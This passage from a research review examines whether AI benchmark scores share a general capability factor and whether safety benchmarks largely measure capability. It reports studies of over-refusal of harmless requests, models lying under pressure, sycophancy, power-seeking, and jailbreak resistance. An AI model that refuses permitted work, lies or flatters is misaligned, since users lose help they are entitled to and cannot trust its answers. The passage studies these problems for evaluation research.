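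Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents without its models also becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, is stronger evidence. It isn't decisive, because training in one industry might also help in others.

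Ruan and colleagues' data provide better evidence for the deep world. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), which explained more than 90% of its variance. The models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in scale, so separate work on each benchmark can hardly explain why the larger ones are better at all of them. However, these were base models from 2024 or earlier, and developers now do much more specialised training after the base model is built.

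As a direct test, Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether it correlates with general capability. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what a model was trained on, so it is hard to tell which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract the most attention, which biases the selection.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and working out a card-sorting rule that changes without warning. Models' average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks, as expected in the deep world. The image version of the pattern test alone correlated at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, because a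 true correlation of 0.6 could produce an estimate as low as 0.09. But the two results show how much the answer could depend on which unusual test a researcher chooses.

### Model size

Larger models do better on most benchmarks, so differences in size could create a general factor, and Kearns argues that they largely do. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language problems. Correlations between tasks averaged 0.64. They ranged from 0.11, between judging statements about sport and solving a logic puzzle about liars, to 0.93, between two tasks about recalling the attributes of listed objects.

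Kearns fitted a curve predicting each task's score from the model's number of parameters, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. Size explained between 12 and 52 percent of the variance, depending on the task. The mean correlation between the remainders was 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, a drop of about a fifth. Size clearly contributes to the factor, but most of the common pattern remained after the subtraction.

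Kearns's own model, the structured capabilities model, adds a step to ordinary factor analysis in which a language model's number of parameters influences its latent traits. It also transforms the percentage scores, which a straight line fits poorly because they flatten out near the guessing rate and near 100 percent.

The ordinary factor model gave one factor with 72 percent of the common variance and another with 16 percent. The structured model gave three, with 41, 36 and 14 percent. The 41 percent factor covers simple counting and parsing and is the first to grow as language models get larger. The 36 percent factor covers steps of reasoning and intuition about language, such as recognising sarcasm. The 14 percent factor covers problems that require keeping track of many steps, and appears mostly in the largest language models. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary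 model was an illusory proxy for scale.

In the comparison behind that conclusion, Kearns both transformed the scores and accounted for size. When Kearns fitted the transformed scores without any information about size, the shares were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and accounting for size added hardly anything. But when Zhu applied a similar transformation to the Artificial Analysis scores, the first factor's share of common variance rose to 91.8 percent. Kearns's three factors may also correlate with one another, in which case a general factor could lie above them.

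The structured model scores better on measures that reward fitting well with few parameters. It also predicted held-out tasks with a smaller average error than principal components did (1.16 against 1.47), although a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed how more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard answered individual questions on six benchmarks. They used confirmatory factor analysis to compare six structures. The RMSEA was 0.09 with six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark, and 0.06 with a single general factor. They preferred a bifactor model, in which every question draws on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. This model had an RMSEA of 0.05 and predicted held-out answers with the smallest average error.

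Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each factor changes with model size, allowing for differences in training and in who submitted the model. The general factor rose steeply and consistently with size. Its slope scored 0.97 on a stability index from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for the raw scores. Of the six specific factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, increased substantially. Size therefore appears to improve scores on most benchmarks almost entirely through the general factor.

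Training affected the specific factors much more. Models tuned to follow instructions scored far higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a benchmark of obeying explicit instructions. They also tended to score lower, though less consistently, on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Of the six benchmarks, IFEval comes closest to testing how developers have trained a model to behave. Its specific factor had no reliable relation to model size, which is a reason not to assume that propensities follow the same pattern as capabilities.

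The leaderboard has defects that no factor model in the study could remove. Many entries are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models. The contributor's identity explained about 9 percent of the variance in scores, twice as much as the model's architecture did. Some pairs of questions were still related after Hardy and colleagues accounted for every factor. When the researchers randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, some of the more flexible structures still fitted well. The general factor is stable on this leaderboard, but the boundaries between the specific factors are much less certain.

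An effect of size is also compatible with a single general ability, contrary to what Kearns's word "proxy" implies. The correlations would look alike whether extra parameters improve one general ability or improve many unrelated skills by similar amounts. Subtracting the effect of size would remove part of the ability itself in the first case, but only a coincidental similarity between skills in the second.

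### Changes over time

Developers do not publish the size of most leading commercial models, so researchers often use the release date to capture general progress. Krakauer measured how the first component changed as the field developed, using four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school arithmetic, MATH for competition problems, and HumanEval for short computer programs. Calculated separately within each period, the results were:

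| Release period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer describes this as a rise and fall. During the peak, every company was training larger versions of similar models on more data, and scores on all four tests rose together. Companies then diverged. Some specialised in code, some changed the architecture, and from late 2024 some released models that reason at length before they answer.

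The figures at the two ends of the series, 79 and 64 percent, are weak evidence. If three models took four unrelated tests, the first component would explain more than 70 percent of the variance on average, and with four models it would explain about 60 percent, because so few rows allow only two or three components. The observed figures are barely above those levels. Krakauer also considers the last period too small for a parallel analysis and treats its apparent second factor as only descriptive.

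The results are better for the two middle periods, where the first component easily exceeded chance and no second component was significant. Adding a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, widened the gap between these periods, with the first component's share of the variance falling from 92 percent in the earlier one to 77 percent in the later one. Each figure comes from only seven models, so one or two unusual models could account for much of the fall.

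Krakauer also pooled the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks and subtracted each benchmark's trend over time. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. All ten correlations stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71, and parallel analysis still kept one factor. The tendency of newer models to score higher on every benchmark therefore accounts for only part of the general factor in this table.

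Removing the first component from Krakauer's data would make the remaining correlations negative on average even if skills did not trade off. The component weighted all five tests almost equally, so what remained of each model's five scores had to sum to about zero. Five quantities that always sum to zero and vary equally have a mean correlation of exactly −0.25. Krakauer found a mean of −0.24, with seven of the ten correlations negative, and read this as evidence that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. The mean does not support that reading, but the tests may still form real groups, since MATH stayed positively correlated with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval.

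Zhu's snapshot is newer and larger. Release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor. Subtracting the effect of release date from every benchmark lowered the factor's share of common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for this change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so its size is very uncertain. Parallel analysis still kept a single factor after the adjustment. The general factor dominates Zhu's table, though it should be hard to find among the models of mid-2026 if it had kept weakening after 2024 as fast as Krakauer's last row suggests.

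Adjusting for date has the same problem as adjusting for size. Later models have better data, better algorithms and more training, so the adjustment removes some real improvement in ability. The adjusted figures are useful for comparing models of the same age, but they do not separate capability from a spurious trend.

### Capability as a yardstick for propensities

A strong common factor in capability scores is well established. Researchers have found mostly positive correlations across different models, tests and methods, and one dimension remains dominant in most of their tables after adjusting for size or date. The factor's exact strength is much less certain, and no particular percentage can serve as the threshold an alignment factor must reach.

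The first factor's share of the variance shrinks as tests are added, so it would be lower for Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours than for Krakauer's five benchmarks even if the behaviours were as closely related to each other as the benchmarks are. A fair comparison needs capability and propensity scores from the same models, with a similar number of tests and the same method.

Developers want all capability scores to rise, and larger and newer models do better on nearly every one. These shared influences could produce a common factor, but they may not apply to propensities such as refusing dangerous requests, resisting flattery and admitting ignorance. A company may work on one of these and neglect the others, and increasing a model's size could improve one while worsening another. A weaker common factor among propensity scores would therefore be unsurprising.

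One possible explanation is that better models score higher on safety tests because they understand the questions better. The general capability factor would then also appear in the safety scores. Researchers can check this by subtracting the part of each safety score that capability predicts. To measure capability, they can use the first component of the capability scores or an existing measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. These measures separate weak models from strong ones well but rank the top models poorly. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard by their general factor, the new order correlated with the old at 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1 percent stayed there.

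The first factor study contained a hint of this overlap. HELM's tasks included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. In Burnell and colleagues' main analysis, these two tasks had the highest loadings on the reasoning factor, above both mathematics benchmarks.

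## Safety benchmarks that largely measure capability

The bias benchmark BBQ shows how a safety test can end up measuring reasoning. *BenchMIRT* (2026), Ai2's analysis of benchmarks, gives the example of a question about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber. A model that relies on stereotypes about age will assume that the grandfather struggled with the phone. But a model can also answer wrongly because it mixed up the two people. More capable models make that mistake less often, so their bias scores can improve even if they rely on stereotypes as much as before.

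For calibration, a short calculation separates the two effects. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. If a model has a confidence of *c* and is right with probability *p*, its expected score is

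*(c − p)² + p(1 − p)*

The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second depends only on how often the model is right. A model that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24, while one that is 95 percent confident and right 95 percent of the time scores about 0.05, where lower is better. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it is right more often.

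Real models show the same effect. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that chat models' Brier scores on MMLU correlated at 0.96 with their accuracy, while calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20 (both measures were reversed so that higher was better). They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. For example, they criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on BBQ's disambiguated questions as a safety metric. The text of those questions contains the answer, and BBQ's creators included them mainly for comparison with the ambiguous ones.

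### Correlating safety scores with capability

Ren and colleagues measured this overlap for dozens of safety benchmarks. They analyzed 26 chat models and 27 base models separately. All the models were openly available and released by early 2024.

They started with a table of models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, medicine, mathematics and reading. After standardising the columns, they extracted the first component, which captured 71 percent of the variance for chat models and 78 percent for base models. Each model's capability score was its score on that component. Among chat models, these scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

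Next they ran the same models on the safety benchmarks, reversing scores where necessary so that higher meant safer. Finally, they correlated each safety benchmark with the capability score using Spearman's rank correlation. This compares the models' positions in the two rankings, so one extreme model can't dominate the result.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
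| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Prefers the truth to a common misconception | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies of the kind people prefer | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Uses the evidence in the text, not a stereotype | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.14 | 0.33 |
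| CrowS-Pairs | Does not favour stereotyped sentences | −0.32 | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for building weapons | −0.91 | −0.89 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average among chat models. By that standard, the first five tests in the table are also capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues estimate that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate strongly with capability. They treat correlations below 0.4 as low. With 26 models, two unrelated tests would have a correlation above 0.4 or below -0.4 about one time in twenty, so most of the low correlations are hard to distinguish from zero. Eight of the 26 chat models are versions of Qwen-1.5,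 which makes the effective sample even smaller.

Tests of what a model knows about good behaviour tend to correlate highly with capability, while tests of how it behaves tend to have low or negative correlations. ETHICS and the sycophancy test both come under machine ethics, yet their correlations have opposite signs. A model can recognise that flattery is wrong and still flatter users. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and behaviour but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlations, because labels had misled researchers before. For instance, "adversarial robustness" covers both jailbreaks and ANLI, a set of reading puzzles chosen because earlier models failed them. Among chat models, ANLI correlated with capability at 0.82 and human-written jailbreaks at −0.31.

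The negative correlations have several possible causes. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Ren and colleagues inverted its accuracy to obtain a safety score. The score therefore measures capability as much as QuALITY does, but with the sign reversed. In the sycophancy test, a model may have to work out what the user thinks before it can agree, and more capable models are better at this. A weak base model may also resist a jailbreak because it cannot write a competent answer to the harmful request.

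A principal component analysis of scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA, QuALITY and WMDP would produce a very large first component. This would be the general capability factor, with WMDP loading in the opposite direction from the rest. Its share of the variance would not be evidence of a general alignment factor, even though all the scores came from safety benchmarks.

The direction of scoring is easy to get wrong. In two versions of the same study, Ren and colleagues report opposite correlations between capability and scores on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures how much a model seeks power and does harm. In the longer version, they report correlations between −0.46 and −0.53 for chat models, meaning that more capable models behaved worse. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they report correlations of 0.46 to 0.55 and conclude that power-seeking declines as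 capability rises. The conference analysis used 22 chat models instead of 26, which could hardly explain the reversal. The correlations are so similar in size that the scoring is probably reversed in one version, so neither conclusion is reliable until someone resolves the discrepancy.

The two versions also classify GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, differently. The longer version treats it as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study how people might supervise models that know more than they do. The conference version includes it among the 14 benchmarks used to calculate the capability score.

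### Abler models also get more safety training

A correlation between safety and capability does not show that capability produced the safe behaviour. Developers released many of the more capable models later, when they also knew more about safety training. shash42 raised this objection in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong summary of the study by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024). On this view, the correlations reflect the recent history of AI development and are weak evidence about the benchmarks. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their most capable models, WMDP's correlation with capability would turn positive without any change to the test. Choosing a different set of models could also change a benchmark's correlation.

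Adamk, one of the study's co-authors, largely accepted the point. He replied that the correlations are not causal and depend on both the models and the capability benchmarks. He regarded them as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist as models improve. He also thought the method made most sense among models that have had the same kinds of training, or even within one model family.

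The base models' results partly address the objection. These models have not had the chat models' later training, so differences in that training can't explain their scores. Capability still correlated at 0.70 with both ETHICS and TruthfulQA among base models, and at 0.84 with BBQ's disambiguated questions. Knowledge and comprehension better explain the scores on these tests.

The jailbreak results support shash42. On human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, it rose from −0.20 among base models to 0.40 among chat models. Chat training therefore changed the relation between capability and safe behaviour, and newer training methods could change it again. On TruthfulQA, larger early models did worse because they had absorbed more human misconceptions, but that trend later reversed. Adamk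 and colleagues expected the same to happen with sycophancy. The negative correlation in their data comes from models from 2024 and earlier, so researchers would have to measure it again for current ones.

### What BenchMIRT found in individual questions

A benchmark's total score can also combine questions that measure different things. Ai2 examined this with BenchMIRT, which applies multidimensional item response theory to individual questions. Ai2 used it to analyze 100 open-weight models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks measure general reasoning, and the other ten come from the safety tests for Ai2's Olmo 3 models.

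Ai2's analysis found two main dimensions, which the researchers named general reasoning and safety, even though they had not specified what each benchmark was meant to measure. The same two dimensions appeared every time they repeated the analysis from scratch. They then correlated the models' positions on each dimension with the models' benchmark scores.

The six reasoning benchmarks correlated with the reasoning dimension at between 0.67 and 0.97. The results for the ten safety benchmarks were more varied:

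| Safety benchmark | Correlation with general reasoning | Size of correlation with safety, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakTrigger | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| StrongReject | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |

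The second column omits the signs because Ai2's published figures conflict with its explanation of them. The six jailbreak and harmful-request benchmarks all have negative correlations with the safety axis, from −0.84 to −0.91, yet Ai2 says that strong performance on them went with safety. The sign of a latent dimension is arbitrary, so higher values on this axis probably mean less safety. Either way, two of the reasoning benchmarks, MATH and IFEval, have the same sign on this axis as the jailbreak benchmarks, with absolute correlations of 0.41 and 0.34. More capable models therefore tended to be somewhat better at resisting jailbreaks, but the relation was weak.

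In this sample, BBQ was almost entirely a test of reasoning. WMDP is a knowledge test scored in reverse, so one would expect it to correlate negatively with reasoning. Its correlation was −0.89, which matches the figure *Safetywashing* reported for a smaller and older set of chat models. HarmBench correlated positively with reasoning, whereas *Safetywashing* found negative correlations between capability and resistance to HarmBench attacks. The two studies used different attacks and different capability measures, but the change is in the direction one would expect from shash42's objection if newer models had received more safety training.

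Some benchmarks measure both general reasoning and safety. WildJailbreak has 2,250 items, of which 250 are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often. Scores on these correlate more with general reasoning, while scores on the harmful prompts correlate more with safety, plausibly because a model must understand a dangerous-looking request to tell that it is harmless. XSTest is split evenly between harmless and harmful requests, and its correlations follow the same pattern. Scores on HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, correlate much less with safety than scores on its requests for help with phishing.

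BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79 percent of the answers Ai2 had held back, compared with 70 percent for a method that assumed each model would do as well on every question as on the benchmark overall. The two dimensions therefore help predict answers to individual questions, but a benchmark's plain average was slightly better for ranking models on held-out questions.

Ai2 acknowledges that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors with eight other safety benchmarks. "Refusal of harmful requests" would be a more exact name than "safety" for Ai2's dimension, because six of the ten safety benchmarks Ai2 used test whether a model refuses harmful requests, often disguised ones, and none is mainly a test of flattery, lying or cheating on tasks.

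There are also statistical reasons for some caution. In human testing, many people usually answer a modest number of questions, whereas BenchMIRT had more than 300 questions for every model. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing that standard IRT methods assume. The contrast between BBQ and the jailbreak benchmarks is too large for these problems to cast doubt on it, but the estimates for single questions are less certain.

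### Separating honesty from accuracy

Researchers can also try to keep capability out of a safety score when they design the test. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) did this for honesty. Tests such as TruthfulQA mostly reward accuracy, but a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is still honest, and one that can answer correctly may still lie. MASK therefore compares what a model states under pressure to lie with the answer it gives without that pressure.

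Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. The researchers separately ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. A judge model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the positions. A model lies when its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is accurate when its belief matches the truth. On 150 examples, the researchers' hand labels matched the automatic ones 86 percent of the time.

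Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (rank correlation 0.87). The honesty score, defined as the share of examples in which the model did not lie, tended to fall as compute increased (−0.60).

The negative figure partly reflects what smaller models do not know. A model with no consistent belief cannot contradict it, and MASK counts such cases, along with evasive replies, as not lying. Four models show how much this matters (all figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the two before it that record clear answers):

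| Model | Accurate | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honest share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 33 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 51 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least often of the models in the study, mainly because it seldom took a clear position that contradicted a consistent belief. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation between honesty and compute became weaker. It disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts at the same prompt. MASK is thus good evidence that scale did not make these models more honest, but weaker evidence that it made them less honest.

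The first three models in the table are quite accurate, yet their rates of lying range from 27 to 63 percent. Capability explains little of that spread, so developers' training choices are a more likely cause. Ren and colleagues also raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12 percentage points by adding an instruction to be honest and truthful, and such an instruction does not make a model more knowledgeable.

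The newest models in the study date from February 2025. Researchers have since used MASK to test ways of making models more honest, as in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), but the correlations with compute still come only from these older models.

### Subtracting capability afterwards

Most safety benchmarks have no such separation built in, so researchers subtract the effect of capability after the fact. They fit a line that predicts each model's safety score from its capability score, and the difference between the actual and predicted scores is the residual score. If *s* and *c* are a model's standardised safety and capability scores, and *r* is the correlation between them across models, then

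*residual = s − rc*

Suppose *r* is 0.8. A strong model with a capability score of 1.5 and a safety score of 1.0 has a predicted safety score of 1.2 and a residual of −0.2. A weak model with a capability score of −1.0 and a safety score of −0.5 has a predicted safety score of −0.8 and a residual of +0.3. The weak model has the higher residual even though it behaved worse on the test. Residuals measure safety relative to models of similar capability, so they are a poor guide for a customer choosing the safer product.

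The share of variance that remains after subtraction is 1 − *r*². At *r* = 0.8 it is 36 percent, and a good part of that may be noise. Subtraction also changes the correlations between safety tests, and with them any common factor. If two tests correlate with each other at *r₁₂* and with capability at *r₁* and *r₂*, their residuals correlate at

*(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))*

Capability can create a common factor among safety tests or hide one. If two tests correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.75 with capability, their residuals after controlling for capability correlate at only 0.09, so nearly all of their apparent relation came from capability. If two tests are uncorrelated, but capability correlates at 0.6 with one and −0.6 with the other, their residuals correlate at 0.56. This is a practical concern when a table includes both knowledge tests like ETHICS and tests like sycophancy,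 on which more capable models did worse. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI also examined residual scores in their study of alignment tests.

Controlling for capability with an imperfect measure leaves some of capability's influence in the residuals. If two tests share nothing except capability, and each correlates with it at 0.8, they will correlate with each other at 0.64. After controlling for a capability score that correlates at 0.9 with true capability, their residuals will still correlate at about 0.25. A weak common factor among residuals could therefore reflect only the capability that the measure missed.

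Subtraction can also remove too much. It is appropriate for BBQ, where a capable model gains points by keeping track of the people in a story. It is also useful for WMDP, where a high residual identifies models that know less about weapons than their general ability would suggest, perhaps because their developers removed that knowledge. But a refusal test might require no special ability, and companies might give their most capable models the most safety training. If the correlation between capability and refusal were 0.9, subtraction would remove 81 percent of the variance in refusal scores, even though all of that variance came from real differences in how the companies trained their models to behave.

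It is harder to decide whether to subtract capability from scores on the harmless requests in WildJailbreak and XSTest, because responding well to them depends partly on understanding them. A model that understands a harmless question about a dangerous-sounding topic can answer it, while one that reacts to alarming words refuses. Subtracting capability makes sense if the researcher wants to know what a model tends to do given what it understands, but it removes part of what the researcher is trying to measure if the question is whether the model treats users properly.

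Adamk and colleagues want developers to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that safety improves as models become more capable. If developers succeeded completely, each model's capability would predict its safety exactly and every residual would be zero. An analysis of residuals would then show no alignment factor, no matter how well the models behaved.

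Comparing models within one family avoids part of this problem. A developer usually gives all sizes of a model similar safety training, so a correlation with capability is more likely to reflect capability itself. But each family has few models. The largest in *Safetywashing* had eight chat models, too few to estimate a correlation precisely, let alone to extract several factors from the residuals.

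## The factors behind refusal and truthfulness benchmarks

In an August 2026 study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked how many traits a set of safety benchmarks measures, without removing the effect of capability from the scores. They make a strong case against a single safety trait, but their evidence for the three traits they propose instead is uneven.

### Eight benchmarks and 134 models

They put the questions from eight benchmarks to 192 chat models, ranging from one billion to about a trillion parameters. The factor analysis uses the 134 models that had a valid score on every question. They dropped questions that every model passed or every model failed, which left 5,067. The last column of this table shows the factor to which they eventually assigned each benchmark:

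| Benchmark | What counts as a pass | Scoring method | Questions | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing a harmful request | Judge model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing a harmful request | Judge model trained for the task | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing a harmful request in an unusual style | Judge model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering a harmless request that looks harmful | Judge model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
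| TruthfulQA | Giving a truthful answer | Automatic text comparison | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing a harmful request | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing a harmful request | String matching | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Responding suitably when harm depends on context | String matching | 200 | Contextual harm |

Estimating one trait per benchmark with item response theory gave them a table of 134 rows and eight columns for the factor analysis.

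The table has no positive manifold. With each benchmark scored in its own direction, the mean correlation between benchmarks is 0.10, compared with means of 0.56 to 0.79 for the capability benchmarks in earlier studies. Some correlations are strongly negative. Models that do well on AHB tend to do badly on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.56.

### One, two or three factors

A single factor explains 47 percent of the variance and fits badly. More factors fit better, though some improvement is automatic. Eight benchmarks have 28 correlations between them, and each added factor uses up more of these to estimate its loadings, so fewer remain to contradict the result:

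| Factors | Variance explained | Reported fit | Correlations left to test the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 | 20 |
| Two | 69% | CFI 0.88 | 13 |
| Three | 77% | CFI 0.97 | 7 |

A three-factor model passes the usual CFI threshold of 0.95, but RMSEA does not indicate a close fit with any number of factors, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute to having only eight benchmarks. Parallel analysis supports three factors in the version that matches their factor method, but only two in the version based on principal components.

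As a further check, they fitted one to four traits directly to the individual answers, without the benchmark-level estimates. They estimated the question parameters on four fifths of the models, then calculated the log-likelihood of the remaining fifth's answers, a measure of how probable the parameters made them. It rose by 14,718 with a second trait, a further 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth. Two traits gave the best BIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. They conclude that there are at least two traits, and use three to describe the finer structure.

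In an earlier study, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate trait to each of six safety benchmarks but did not test whether a single trait underlay all six. They warned that safety might not be a single trait, since a model can resist direct harmful requests and still follow malicious instructions hidden in a document.

### Refusal strictness and the average safety score

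The correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is 0.89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77. Reversing the sign of the OR-Bench-Hard scores gives the three benchmarks a mean correlation of 0.78, so their first component would capture at least 85 percent of their variance. All three mostly measure how readily a model refuses. The models that refuse most readily turn down most dangerous requests and many harmless ones, while those that refuse least readily answer both.

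The same trait emerges when the analysis allows only one. In the one-trait fit to individual answers, HarmBench loads at +0.92, SORRY-Bench at +0.90 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64. The best single summary of these benchmarks therefore measures strictness, and a higher value is not always better. Ai2's BenchMIRT analysis likewise found one dimension that mostly reflected refusal of harmful requests.

An average hides this trade-off. Take two invented models:

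| | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 95 | 90 | 25 | 70 |
| Permissive model | 70 | 65 | 75 | 70 |

The strict model refuses three quarters of the harmless requests, and the permissive one helps with about a third of the harmful ones, but their average scores are equal. If the tester adds AHB, on which they score 90 and 60 respectively, the averages become 75 and 67.5. The strict model now appears safer, although AHB mostly measures what HarmBench already measured.

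Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging makes the total more coherent. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for the three benchmarks, a ranking based on 25 well-chosen questions correlated at 0.96 with the full ranking, up from 0.79. But a model then scores higher for refusing harmless requests, so the total is a poor target for developers even though it measures strictness well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct traits separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

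Real models can differ as much as the invented pair. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two training methods that produced similar safety on HarmBench. One of the resulting models refused almost every harmless prompt in OR-Bench-Hard, while the other refused them about as often as the starting model did.

A high refusal rate can also reflect poor judgement. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts at several levels of risk and found that providers differed most on legitimate research requests, more than half of which were refused by three models. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of these harmless prompts but only 51.9 percent of the borderline ones.

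Strictness does not appear to simply reflect capability. *FalseReject* (2025) found that neither model size nor general language ability strongly predicted how often a model refused harmless requests. GPT-4.5 and o1, among the most capable models of their time, answered fewer of these requests than the very small Llama 3.2 1B.

### The two smaller factors

The truthfulness factor is based on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, which correlate at 0.52. The factor's correlation with refusal strictness is 0.01, so a model's strictness barely predicts its score on this factor. The name "truthfulness" fits TruthfulQA but not Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they named the factors informally, by looking at the content of the benchmarks.

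The strictness and truthfulness factors have a correlation of 0.01, so AHB and TruthfulQA would be almost uncorrelated if AHB measured only strictness and TruthfulQA only truthfulness. Their scores correlate at −0.56, so at least one of the benchmarks must also measure something else. That may be general capability, since more capable models scored higher on TruthfulQA in *Safetywashing*. The eight benchmarks include no capability test, so the factor analysis cannot separate truthfulness from knowledge.

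Contextual harm is the weakest of the three factors. It too rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58. One correlation cannot determine two loadings, since 0.76 and 0.76 would reproduce it as well as 0.60 and 0.97. Choosing between such solutions requires the pair's relations with the other six benchmarks. The factor also correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. The best reason to treat them as separate factors is that AdvBench and Health-ORSC do not share the strong negative relation to OR-Bench-Hard.

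Of the eight benchmarks, only these two are scored by string matching, in which a program looks for set phrases such as "I cannot". The factor may therefore partly reflect how models word their refusals, though nobody has tested this. If a recognised phrase counts as a pass on both benchmarks, a model that declines in other words will lose marks on both, and that alone will make the two sets of scores correlate.

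In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 responses from 32 models and counted 94 refusals. A list of 31 phrases from HarmBench missed 41 of them, mostly those worded indirectly. The judge model from SORRY-Bench found 93 percent of the 94.

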